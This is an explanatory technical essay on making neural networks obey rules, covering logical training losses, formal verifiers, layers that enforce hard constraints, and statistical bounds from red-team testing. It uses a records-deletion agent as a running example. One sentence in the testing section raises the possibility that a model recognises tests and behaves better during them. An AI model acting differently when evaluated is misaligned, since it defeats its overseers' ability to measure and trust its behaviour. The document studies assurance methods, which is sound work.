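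Affeldt and colleagues use the word "sound" in a different sense. They encoded DL2, four fuzzy logics and a logic named STL in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They report finding and fixing errors in the literature, and they prove that new systems of inference rules for DL2 and for a restricted form of STL are sound. Here, "sound" means that each step of reasoning within the logic is valid, not that a network with a low loss obeys its rule.

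### From one input to every input

Even a perfectly sound loss settles the matter only for the input at which someone computes it, whereas the consent rule has to hold for requests that nobody has tried. A very small network is enough to show the difference. It has two inputs: *c*, which is 1 if the owner has consented and 0 if the consent field is empty, and *u*, the urgency of the request, from 0 to 1. It calculates

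- *h*₁ = max(0, *u* + *c*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, 1 − *u* + *c*)
- *s* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.6

and the agent deletes the record if *s* is above 0. With consent, *s* is always 1.4. Without it, *s* is always −0.6, so the network obeys the rule.

Suppose *s* also includes the term 40 × [max(0, *u* − 0.7) − 2 max(0, *u* − 0.75) + max(0, *u* − 0.8)], which is 0 except between *u* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.8, where it forms a spike that reaches 2 at *u* = 0.75. If a tester tries urgencies of 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 without consent, *s* is −0.6 every time and the hard loss shows no violation. Yet the agent deletes records without consent whenever the urgency is between 0.715 and 0.785.

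Training methods try to find such places with an attack called projected gradient descent. It starts from a training input and changes it step by step in the direction that increases the logical loss, while staying within a small region around the original input. Training then lowers the loss at the worst input the attack has found. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan point out that this minimises only a lower bound on the worst loss in the region. In the example, an attack that starts at *u* = 0.5 doesn't move, because the output is flat there.

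The theorem by Capucci and colleagues does not close this gap, because it applies to rules without "for every", and they leave the search over inputs to the attack. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) writes that among several known fuzzy logics, only Gödel's has a sound and complete extension with "for every" and "there exists", and that its operators don't suit gradient descent. A better logic would help training, but a verifier would still have to find the largest loss over infinitely many inputs.

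### How a verifier bounds the output

A verifier takes a trained network *f*, a condition *P* on its inputs and a condition *Q* on its outputs, and tries to prove that every input meeting *P* produces an output meeting *Q*. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid each other. It has five inputs, which describe distance, angles and speeds, and chooses among five pieces of advice, including "clear of conflict". One property to be verified is that the network never gives this advice when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

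For the records agent, *P* is "*c* = 0 and *u* is between 0 and 1", and *Q* is "*s* is at most 0". A simple method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. In the version without the spike, *h*₁ and *h*₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so *s* lies between −1.6 and 0.4. The upper bound is above 0, so the verifier can't yet determine whether the rule holds. The bound is loose because the method treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as independent, although one rises exactly as the other falls.

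The verifier can then split the range. If *u* is between 0 and 0.5, *h*₁ is at most 0.5 and *h*₂ is at most 1, so *s* is at most −0.1. In the other half, the bounds on *h*₁ and *h*₂ swap, and the limit on *s* is the same. Together, these calculations prove that *s* is negative for every urgency, including untested values. For the version with the spike, splitting cannot produce such a proof, and an exact verifier would return a counterexample such as *u* = 0.75.

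Exact verifiers such as Marabou always reach an answer given enough time, but the problem is NP-hard. Splitting the range of each pixel in two for a small image of 784 pixels would produce 2^784 boxes. Faster verifiers use looser bounds. If they report success, the property holds, but if they fail, it may still hold.

The proved statement is that for every urgency from 0 to 1, the network does not delete a record whose consent field is empty. The statement doesn't include the weight λ, so it means the same whether the developer used a λ of 0.1 or 100, or trained without the rule. The weight affects only whether training produces a network that passes. In Flinkow and colleagues' experiments, λ changes throughout training to keep the two losses in balance, so there is no single value to report. With a proof, an outsider no longer needs the first two premises of the argument for checkability,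 about the rule's score and its weight, because the proof concerns the true-or-false rule and the finished network.

### One specification for training and proof

If one team writes the rule as a loss and another writes it as a property for the verifier, the two versions may differ. Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found such discrepancies even for simple properties. They also criticise VNN-LIB, the usual format for verifiers, because a property of images that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in that format. An outsider would have to read those lines to know what a proof establishes.

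Vehicle, a specification language, addresses both problems. The developer writes the rule once, and the system translates it into a loss for training and a query for Marabou. Training and proof then form a cycle:

1. Train the network with the loss.
2. Ask the verifier to prove the rule.
3. If the proof fails, train again and repeat the check.

Vehicle can also pass the proved property to Agda, a language for writing machine-checked proofs, for use in a proof about a larger program. Komendantskaya divides such a proof into three steps, using the example of one car following another. If the closing speed is *v* and the brakes can slow the car at a rate *B*, a gap of more than *v*²/(2*B*) is enough to stop in time. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. The first step proves, in terms of the network's input and output numbers, that it brakes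 at least this hard in every such situation. The second shows that the property still holds when those numbers are translated to and from real speeds and distances. The third proves that a car with such a controller never hits the one in front.

For the records agent, the second step would have to show that the program sets *c* to 0 whenever the consent field is empty, and the third that no delete command reaches the database by another route.

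The verifier itself can also be wrong. Komendantskaya notes that even exact verifiers have software bugs and rounding errors that an attacker could exploit. Researchers have therefore extended Marabou to output evidence for each proof. They also built a small checker for this evidence and proved the checker correct with the theorem prover Imandra. Even then, a proof may not hold for the deployed network, because verifiers often reason about real numbers while the network calculates with rounded ones.

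### Measured violations after training

The loss reduces violations by very different amounts in different experiments. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained a network to recognise German traffic signs under a rule about groups of related signs, such as all speed limits. The rule required the network's total probability for each group to be either very high or very low. When trained without the rule, the network satisfied it 22% of the time and recognised 57% of signs correctly. Training with the rule, expressed in each of five logics, raised satisfaction to between 75% and 99% but lowered accuracy to between 28% and 35%.

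*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) presents a driving dataset of 22 videos filmed from a car, with 243 rules for labelling them. A network has to choose among 41 labels for each object in a frame, and the rules exclude impossible combinations, such as a traffic light that is both red and green. Six leading models of the time, trained without the rules, broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions. The more accurate models did not always break fewer rules.

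They then added a logical loss, using three fuzzy logics and weights of 1, 10 and 100. This often improved accuracy slightly, and the best model's score rose from 30.8 to 31.8. But no combination of logic and weight significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. An observer would therefore have learned almost nothing about compliance from seeing the developer raise the weight from 1 to 100.

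The 90% figure probably makes the models look more dangerous than they were. Two of the rules require certain labels, such as at least one for the kind of object. A model that isn't confident enough to assign any label therefore breaks both, and most predictions broke about two rules. But all six models sometimes labelled a traffic light as both red and green. The Łukasiewicz loss can't reliably correct this, as the earlier traffic-light example showed.

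### How often the proof succeeds

Flinkow and colleagues then measured how often a verifier could prove the rule after training. They used two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes and shoes), and 340 photographs of dice. For each test image, the rule had to hold for every image in which no pixel differed from the test image by more than a set amount. They repeated each experiment with five random starting points, translated the rules with Vehicle and limited Marabou to 30 seconds per proof. The table lists the average percentage of test images for which Marabou proved the rule.

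| Rule | No rule in training | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rate a shoe above the correct garment, or the reverse | 19.0 | 31.0 | 25.8 | 87.2 |
| Report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces of a die | 6.2 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| Score the correct digit above a fixed threshold | 2.0 | 24.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| Score the correct digit highest | 0 | 10.4 | 0 | 46.0 |

QLL did best or tied for best on all four rules, and it lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. The size of its advantage is uncertain. On the last rule, the standard deviation across the five runs was 23 points. On a simpler rule about dice, which only forbids reporting two opposite faces at once, the best QLL and STL settings reached 83% and 82%. The networks in the first column also had no training against attacks, so their low figures can't be attributed to the missing logic alone.

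The experiments provide strong evidence that a failed attack is a poor substitute for proof. On the last rule, an attack that used the Gödel loss failed on 95% of images for networks trained with that loss. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the same networks with the QLL loss, the attack failed on only 0.3%. Marabou found a violation near almost every image it checked. It left 0.4% undecided and proved the rule for none.

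Even at a rate of 100%, each proof covers only the small region around one image, so a new photograph needs a new proof. The rate on a random sample gives only a statistical estimate of how often that proof would succeed.

*Certified training* may raise these rates. It reduces an upper bound on the loss, of the kind a verifier calculates, instead of the worst loss that an attack finds. If that bound is low enough for a region, the rule holds throughout the region. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan name certified training as the immediate focus of their work.

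### Networks that feed probabilistic rules

So far the rule has been a test of a network's output, but in other systems the rules are part of the system and process the network's output. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) describes a car with two networks. One estimates the probability of a red light and the probability of a car in front, and the other gives probabilities for braking and accelerating that sum to one. The rule is that the car brakes if there is a red light or a car in front.

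Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for a red light, 0.8 for a car in front, 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating. The rule holds if the car brakes, or if it accelerates with a clear road and no red light. The probability that it holds is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. Computer scientists call this sum over all the satisfying cases a weighted model count. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) explains that computing this count is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP-hard problem. Programmers usually translate the rule once into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which gives the sum quickly for any set of probabilities.

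A verifier has to find the lowest value of that sum when each probability can vary within a range. The lowest value always occurs with every probability at one end of its range, but *n* probabilities have 2^*n* such combinations. Manginas and colleagues prove that the exact problem is NP^#P-hard, because it combines a search through these combinations with a #P-hard count for each one. Even after the circuit is built, the remaining problem for each input is NP-hard.

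They avoid the search by attaching the circuit to the networks and passing ranges through the whole system. For example, if the probability of braking is between 0.6 and 0.8, that of a red light between 0.5 and 0.7, and that of a car in front between 0.7 and 0.9, the true lowest probability that the rule holds is 0.612. The range method gives 0.606 because it ignores that the probabilities of braking and accelerating add up to 1. This loss of precision mattered little in a test on adding handwritten digits. With five digits, the method proved 76.7% of cases, and an exact treatment of the rules proved 78.3%.

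Manginas and colleagues also applied it to colour frames of 240 by 320 pixels from ROAD-R, using two six-layer networks. Each check took about 0.09 seconds.

| Largest change to any pixel | Frames proved |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

These changes are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004, so the method proved nothing for changes a quarter that size, although the networks may well have behaved properly there. The property is also weaker than it sounds, because a frame passes if the system's own probability that the rule holds stays above 0.5. A frame could therefore pass even if the system gave the car a 49% chance of breaking the rule.

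In a Markov logic network, each rule has a weight. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) defines a pipeline in which several neural networks each pass a probability to a reasoning component, which can be a Markov logic network, and seeks guarantees for the whole pipeline.

Suppose a network reads an owner's letter and estimates the probability *q* of consent. A Markov logic network combines this estimate with the consent rule at weight 5 and a task rule for deletion at weight 2. The probability of deletion is then

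*a*/(*a* + e^(−2)), where *a* = *q* + (1 − *q*)e^(−5)

If a verifier proves that *q* stays between 0.01 and 0.1 for every small change to the scanned letter, the probability of deletion stays between 11% and 44%. A system with soft rules can therefore have a real guarantee, but the proof no longer applies if anyone changes the rules' weights or the network's parameters. Even an infinite weight for the consent rule would lower the upper limit only to 42%, because the model can also satisfy the rule by raising the probability that the owner consented.

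### The limits of size and specification

Verifiers have become a mature research tool. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed in that year's annual competition, on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. The organisers require common file formats and run every program on hardware of equal cost, so outsiders can compare the results.

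Size remains a severe limit, especially for exact methods. In Manginas and colleagues' tests, Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image to check a digit classifier with four main layers. Flinkow and colleagues chose networks of about that depth, with only four and eight channels in their image-processing layers, and describe their experiments as purely demonstrative. Even so, the proofs took almost nine days of computing, more than twice as long as the training. Interval methods can handle the larger driving networks in a fraction of a second, but only for the tiny changes in the table. Language models, with billions of parameters, are far larger than any of the networks in these demonstrations.

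Even a faster verifier would need a mathematical condition *P* that picks out the relevant inputs before it could prove that a language model gives no harmful advice. For ACAS Xu, engineers can write *P* as ranges of distance and speed. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that for images and text there is usually no precise definition of the inputs a network will encounter. Researchers therefore use small regions around known examples. This makes some sense for a photograph, since a slightly brighter picture of a shoe still shows a shoe. But a language model receives text as lists of numbers. A small change to those numbers may not correspond to any sentence, and a harmless rewording can change them a great deal.

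The condition *Q* on the output is even harder to state exactly. "Take two more tablets" can be good advice or lethal, depending on the medicine, the patient and what the patient has already taken, much of which may not be in the conversation. A developer could replace "harmful" with "a particular classifier scores the reply above 0.5", which is a formal property, but the classifier's mistakes would carry over to the proof. The developer could also forbid a fixed list of phrases, which is easy to state exactly, but a short program that checks each reply before sending it would enforce that rule without any proof about the network.

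## Building the rule into the network's output

A program that checks each output can block a forbidden one, but the system then needs a replacement. A developer can provide one by adding a final layer that replaces any forbidden output with a permitted one. The output then obeys the rule whatever the network's parameters are, and training can take the correction into account.

### Moving an output into the permitted set

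The permitted set contains every output that obeys the rule. A projection layer leaves an output in this set unchanged and moves any other output to a point in the set, often the nearest one. For a single linear constraint *a*·*y* ≤ *b*, where *y* is the list of outputs and *a* a list of coefficients, the nearest point is

*y* − *a* × max(*a*·*y* − *b*, 0) / |*a*|²

Here *a*·*y* is the sum of the outputs multiplied by their coefficients, and |*a*|² is the sum of the squared coefficients.

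Suppose again that the records agent takes the action with the highest score and chooses the safer one in a tie. When the consent field is empty, "delete" must not score higher than "ask the owner", so *a* = (1, −1, 0) and *b* = 0. With scores of 2 for "delete", 1 for "ask" and 0 for "leave alone", *a*·*y* is 1 and |*a*|² is 2. The layer lowers "delete" by 0.5 and raises "ask" by 0.5, so both score 1.5 and the agent asks. If "delete" had started at 50, both would have ended at 25.5 and the agent would still have asked, whereas under a soft constraint with a finite weight, a high enough starting score for "delete" leads to deletion.

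This works only if the agent takes the action with the highest score. An agent that samples with softmax would still delete the record 45% of the time at scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. For that agent, the layer has to set the probability of deletion to zero and rescale the other probabilities, to 73% for "ask" and 27% for "leave alone". An outside checker therefore has to confirm that the constraint applies to the quantity that determines the action.

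### Several rules at once

With several constraints, correcting one violation can cause another, and finding the nearest permitted point usually means solving an optimisation problem for every input. HardNet uses a direct formula instead. It calculates how far each constrained combination of outputs lies outside its limits, then makes one correction that brings every violating combination back to its limit and leaves the others unchanged.

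HardNet can return a permitted point that is not the nearest one. Suppose "delete" must also not score higher than "leave alone", and the scores are 2, 1 and 2.5. The nearest permitted scores are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5. HardNet returns 1.67, 1.67 and 2.17 because it preserves the gap of 0.5 between "delete" and "leave alone".

A layer that always returned "ask the owner" would also obey the rule but would be useless. HardNet is not so restrictive. Min and Azizan prove that if ordinary networks can approximate every function in some class as closely as desired, HardNet can do the same for every function in that class that obeys the constraints. The proof bounds the error after the correction in terms of the error before it. This is easiest to see for nearest-point projection onto a convex set, which brings a forbidden output closer to every permitted one, including the target. The theorem shows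 that a suitable network exists, but training may not find it.

HardNet's guarantee requires that some output satisfies all the constraints and that no constrained combination of outputs can be derived from the others. The second condition limits the number of combinations to the number of outputs. Zhao and colleagues show that HardNet can return a forbidden output when the second condition fails. Their method, CAffNet, accepts any number of linear constraints. For each group of constraints, it calculates a candidate output that lies exactly on the limits of that group. It discards the candidates that break any other constraint and returns the remaining one closest to the network's proposal. If some output satisfies all the constraints, at least one candidate remains.

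The disadvantage is that the number of groups grows quickly. Ten constraints on five outputs give 637 groups, and twenty constraints on ten outputs give about 617,000. A reduced version, which considers only single constraints and the largest groups, cut the running time by about 45% in one experiment.

### Solving for the last layer

Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, choose the network's parameters so that its outputs need no correction. Their method handles rules of the form "if the input meets condition P, the output meets condition C". One example resembles the consent rule: a bank must refuse a loan to anyone who earns less than $5,000 and has no credit history. Training repeats four steps:

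1. From the ranges of the inputs, calculate ranges for all the values that can reach the last layer.
2. Pass the facts that the rule mentions, such as salary, to the last layer unchanged.
3. Use a solver to find parameters for the last layer that obey the rule everywhere in those ranges and fit the training examples as well as possible.
4. Adjust the earlier layers by ordinary training.

The fourth step can break the rule, so the method saves networks only after the third step. The guarantee covers every input within the chosen ranges, which Goyal and colleagues suggest taking from the training data. The guarantee would then not cover an applicant who earns less than anyone in that data.

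### What enforcement costs

The table compares networks trained with a penalty to networks with enforced constraints. Lower numbers are better in the third column. The networks with enforced constraints had no violations in any of these tests.

| Task | Violations with a penalty | Error or cost (penalty / enforced) | Training time (penalty / enforced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet: fitting a curve | Largest excess 3.70 | 2.36 / 0.16 | 3.9 s / 5.6 s |
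| HardNet: steering around two obstacles | Largest excess 6.92 | 480 / 519 | 4.3 h / 6.2 h |
| CAffNet: steering around three obstacles | 2.6% of constraints | 438,000 / 862,000 | 2.9 s / 12.0 s per round |
| DeepSaDe: predicting household expenses | 6.5% of predictions | 30.5 / 38.4 | 4 min / 28 h |
| DeepSaDe: deciding on loans | None | 20% / 20% | 45 s / 7 min |

In the curve-fitting task, enforcement also improved accuracy. Min and Azizan trained the networks on 50 examples from the middle of the input range and tested them on the whole range. The penalty applied only at the training inputs, and the network trained with it had a larger maximum violation (3.70) than the network trained without the rule (3.16). The enforced constraints kept the curve out of the forbidden regions even in parts of the range with no examples.

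Enforcing the rule raised the cost of steering by 8% in one experiment and nearly doubled it in the other. Part of the difference is probably because a controller can lower that cost by ignoring the rule. Zhao and colleagues also tested HardNet on the second task, which had more constraints than HardNet's guarantee allows. HardNet broke 2.6% of them, the same proportion as the penalty-trained network.

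In the loan experiment, two kinds of penalty training produced no violations on the actual applicants, but the verifier Marabou found nearby counterexamples for about 0.2% of them, so a test without violations can mislead. For household expenses, Marabou found nearby counterexamples for 97% of the cases, although only 6.5% of the predictions broke a rule. Enforcing the rule for loans removed a small remaining risk without a measurable loss of accuracy. The loss was much larger when the task was to read four handwritten digits whose sum had to exceed 10. DeepSaDe read 6.6% of the sequences completely correctly, compared with 24% for a network trained without the rule.

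### Curved limits and divided sets

The HardNet and CAffNet formulas need constraints with flat boundaries, but many physical limits are curved. A program can replace a curved boundary with a flat approximation, correct the output and repeat. For the rule *y*² ≤ 1 and a proposed output of 2, this gives 1.25, then 1.025, then 1.0003. The violation quickly becomes tiny, but in exact arithmetic no finite number of steps removes it.

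HardNet++ takes smaller steps of this kind so that they also work with several constraints. Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks exponentially towards zero if the constraints are smooth enough and the corrections cannot get stuck away from the permitted set. They tested the method on a vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle, starting from 100 positions. After 500 steps, the largest violation of the obstacle constraint was 0.006, compared with 0.045 for penalty training.

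A developer can allow for such errors by tightening the rule. If the program aims for *y*² ≤ 0.99 in the example above, the third step gives 0.995, which satisfies the original limit of 1. The guarantee still requires the program to get close enough on every input, but a final check can easily confirm this for each output by testing it against the formula.

*DiffSlack* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026) applies repeated correction to 200 curved constraints on a vehicle's path. It turns each inequality *g*(*y*) ≤ 0 into the equation *g*(*y*) + *s*² = 0, and the network predicts *s* along with the path. Any exact solution obeys the inequality because *s*² cannot be negative. However, the correction stops when the error falls below 0.001 or after 50 steps, so the solution may not be exact. On 20,000 test scenarios, 93.8% of its paths were collision-free, compared with 72.7% for penalty training.

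Wang and colleagues describe the layer's constraints as hard, and the layer is a clear improvement, but about 1,240 paths still failed. Some failures may come from stopping early. Others may come from the formula, which treats the vehicle as three circles, whereas the test used its exact rectangular outline. The success rate doesn't show how many failures came from each cause.

Repeated correction can also stay inside the permitted set from the start. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) does this for sets shaped like an ellipse. Its layer starts at the centre of the set and moves towards the network's proposal in steps small enough never to cross the boundary. Stopping early therefore still gives a permitted output, though it may be farther from the proposal than necessary.

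They used ten such steps to control a simulated drone in narrow mazes. Before any training, every flight without the layer hit a wall, while flights with the layer avoided the walls but never reached the goal. When they trained the network on 10,000 examples with the layer included, the drone reached its goal in 102 of 108 flights, compared with 60 when they added the layer after training. With the full dataset of about 83,000 examples, it reached its goal in 96 flights with the layer included in training and 102 with the layer added afterwards, so including the layer in training does not always help.

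A permitted set may also consist of separate pieces. Suppose the records agent must either keep a record intact or erase it completely. The only permitted fractions of deleted fields are then 0 and 1. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) trains a second network to estimate which piece is nearest, then projects the output onto that piece. The output is always permitted, however badly the second network performs, as long as at least one piece is not empty. But if the second network chooses the wrong piece, a proposal to delete 10% of the fields could become complete erasure, which this rule allows.

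### When the rule, its formula or its facts are wrong

All these methods need a formula for the permitted set. For the consent rule, a developer can write one using the consent field. A rule such as "give no harmful advice" has no exact formula, so it is as hard to enforce this way as to prove. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover only the specified constraints and do not show that the list is complete or that the model of the system is accurate.

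Chung and Kousik's experiments show the effect of a wrong formula. They simulated an object moving along a line and trained a network to learn which states were safe. When they had verified the learned set, all 3,000 simulated runs were safe. With an unverified set, about 20 runs broke the safety constraints, although the projection worked as designed.

In Findeisen and colleagues' tests, gusts pushed the drone out of its safe region even though every command was permitted. Their formula could also be stricter than necessary. The layer corrected about two fifths of the commands from a fully trained network, but a correction does not mean the drone was about to hit something.

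The formula also has to be given correct facts. Suppose 5,000 owners have refused consent, but 1% of their consent fields are wrongly set to "yes". The layer then leaves about 50 records unprotected. By comparison, a rule of weight 5 with correct fields led to about 33 wrongful deletions in the earlier example. With this error rate, correcting the database may protect owners more than replacing the soft rule with a hard one. For rules about images, Goyal and colleagues point out that recognising the relevant object is a separate prediction task, which their method does not cover.

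When a fact is uncertain, a soft rule can use its probability directly, as in the earlier example of an owner's letter. A hard rule based on the same letter needs a probability cutoff, and any error that puts a case on the wrong side of the cutoff has its full effect.

Soft rules also allow exceptions. A hard consent rule will always block the deletion of a record whose owner has refused, even if a court orders it. A stronger rule about court orders can outweigh a soft consent rule, but so can three ordinary tickets. If the developer can foresee an exception, a more precise hard rule is easier to check, such as "delete a record only if its owner has consented or a court has ordered its erasure". The case for soft rules is strongest for exceptions that nobody foresaw, but then the developer can't know in advance which considerations will override the rule.

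### When two hard rules conflict

Suppose the developer keeps the original consent rule and adds a second hard rule that the agent must carry out every erasure order the same day. Let *D* be the fraction of a record that the agent deletes. If a court orders the record erased and its owner refuses consent, the first rule requires *D* to be 0 and the second requires it to be 1, so no output satisfies both.

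An enforcement layer may not reveal that no output satisfies both rules. If the network proposes 0.67, HardNet's formula adds 0.33 to reach the lower limit of 1 and subtracts 0.67 to reach the upper limit of 0. The result, 0.33, breaks both rules. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that a permitted output exists, so the program has to test whether one does. CAffNet would have no candidates left. ShardNet can detect that every piece is empty, but Chung and Kousik say that it then needs a backup policy. The records agent could refer the case to a person as its backup, but a delay past midnight would still break the second rule.

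*PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) tested several layers that enforce all constraints at once. In 100 simulated runs with three obstacles and noisy observations, three of these layers could find a permitted command throughout the run in only 78%, 44% and 35% of runs. In a driving simulation, one of them, BarrierNet, never crashed when it only had to avoid obstacles, but crashed in every run when it also had to stay in its lane.

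PoSafeNet handles conflicts by ranking the rules. It corrects the output for lower-ranked rules first and higher-ranked ones later, so a later correction may undo an earlier one. *D* ends at 1 if the court order ranks higher and at 0 if consent does. With a single order of corrections, the last rule always holds, and the others hold unless a later correction breaks them.

In the driving test, avoiding collisions ranked above staying in the lane. With PoSafeNet, the car never crashed, but it spent 20% to 37% of the time outside its lane, depending on the version. Wong and colleagues describe this system's safety as an empirical result, because the driving task may not meet their theorem's conditions on rules of equal rank. They designed their navigation and robot-arm tasks to meet those conditions.

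### Weighted preferences inside hard limits

A developer can use a few hard rules to define the permitted outputs and weights to choose among them. PSL allows this combination, and DeepSaDe uses it in training, treating the rule as hard and the fit to the examples as soft. In Min and Azizan's steering task, the network minimises a weighted objective based on position and control effort, while the projection layer enforces the safety constraints.

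For the records agent, the hard constraint is a short program that removes "delete" from the options when the consent field is empty. The agent then asks the owner with probability 73% and otherwise leaves the record alone. Suppose the developer adds a preference of weight 2 against contacting an owner twice in one week. If the agent has already written to the owner that week, the probability of asking again falls to 27%. The developer could raise this weight to 200, or give the task rule a weight of 1,000, without making deletion possible.

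The guarantee comes entirely from the program that removes the option. To confirm it, an outsider has to read that program and check that no delete command can bypass it. They don't need the weights, which affect only how useful the agent is and how often it bothers people.

The separation disappears if the developer adds "slack" to keep the permitted set from ever being empty. Slack lets the system exceed a limit in exchange for a penalty, which makes the limit a soft constraint again, even inside a component called a safety layer. In Wong and colleagues' obstacle test, slack raised the share of runs in which BarrierNet always found a command from 44% to 83%.

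## Measuring the violation rate instead of proving it

When nobody can prove that a system follows a rule on every input, or write the rule as a formula that a program can enforce, a tester can run the system many times and count the violations. The count gives an upper bound on the failure rate, and the tester needs to see only the outputs, not the rules, weights or parameters.

### No violations in *n* trials

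Suppose a tester sends the records agent 300 requests to delete records whose owners have refused, and the agent deletes none of them. If the true rate of wrongful deletion were *p*, the chance of seeing no deletions would be (1 − *p*)^300. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 4.9%, and it is smaller for any higher rate, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

If *n* trials produce no violations, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/*n* rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a certain complication, provided they had more than 30 patients. Supporting a claim of at most one violation in a million takes about three million trials without a violation.

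*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to eight sets of prompts for testing the safety of language models. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to support a rate of 1%. The largest has 2,100, which is too few to support 0.1%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance that a system with a rate of 0.1% gets this result |
|---|---|---|
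| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | Practically none |

The 95% describes the test method rather than the particular agent, since an agent with a violation rate of exactly 1% would still pass about one such test in twenty. To pass reliably, an agent needs a rate well below 1%. A 95% chance of 300 clean trials requires a rate of at most about 0.017%, which is 58 times lower. A tester who allows one violation needs 473 trials to support the same 1% bound.

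A rule's weight affects the bound only by changing how the agent behaves. In the earlier example, a consent rule of weight 5 led to a violation rate of 0.67%, and the agent would pass the 300-request test 13% of the time. At weight 10, it would pass almost 99% of the time. At either weight, passing supports the same claim, that the violation rate is below 1%. Confirming the much lower rate at weight 10 would take about 66,000 requests without a violation.

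### What the test takes for granted

The calculation assumes independent trials. If a tester runs each of 100 requests 30 times and the agent handles a given request the same way every time, the 3,000 runs contain only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.1%.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how AI developers report results at or near zero. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, while Google, in its Gemini report, allowed 5 to 30, depending on the task. The paper warns against treating such counts as independent trials. It adds that "0%" without a number of trials or a rounding rule need not mean there were no violations, since 4 in 1,000 also rounds to 0%.

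A judge also has to recognise the violations. If it misses half of them, 300 clean trials support an upper bound of only 2% on the violation rate. Many tests use another model as the judge, and its error rate can exceed the violation rate being measured. For example, human experts rejected about 6% of the replies that Pandit and colleagues' cost model had passed.

The developer must not report results from a test they also used to improve the system. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the agent, each with a true violation rate of 1%, on 300 requests each. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version shows no violations is 63%. The developer can correct for this by requiring each version to handle about 600 requests without a violation, instead of 300, or by testing the chosen version on new requests.

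Finally, the test requests must come from the conditions in which people will use the agent. This assumption fails if users change their habits, or if the model recognises tests and behaves better during them.

### Choosing a threshold from data

A developer can test a finished system to measure its violation rate, but can also use data to set that rate. Suppose a network reads each owner's letter and scores how clearly the letter gives consent, and the agent deletes a record only if the score is at least λ. Raising λ can only prevent deletions, so it cannot increase the number of violations.

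Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, chooses λ from a set of *n* labelled cases called the calibration set. Let *R*(λ) be the average loss on those cases, *B* the largest possible loss and α the average loss that the developer will accept. The method picks the lowest λ for which

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × *R*(λ) + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

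For the records agent, the loss is 1 for a wrongful deletion and 0 otherwise. With 999 labelled requests and α = 1%, the condition becomes (violations + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.01, so the method picks the lowest threshold that leaves at most nine violations. The added 1 covers the case where the next request is a violation.

The proof groups the next request with the 999 known cases and assumes that all 1,000 are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The next request is then equally likely to be any member of the group. If we knew all 1,000 outcomes, we could pick the lowest threshold with at most ten violations, and the next request would be one of those violations with probability at most 1%. The threshold chosen from the 999 known cases is at least as high, so the probability of a violation is still at most 1%.

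*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the result is an average over both the next case and the random choice of calibration data. A developer with an unlucky calibration set can therefore get a threshold with a violation rate above α. Because the method controls only the average, it can support an average of 1% with 99 clean cases, while the 95% bound needs 299.

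Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments. In one, a network marked polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the fraction of polyp pixels it missed. They set a target of 10%, calibrated on 1,000 images and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the measured loss probably exceeded 10% in nearly half of the repetitions.

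The original method also requires the loss never to rise as the threshold increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for losses that don't meet this condition, but those guarantees depend on how much the risk changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration data.

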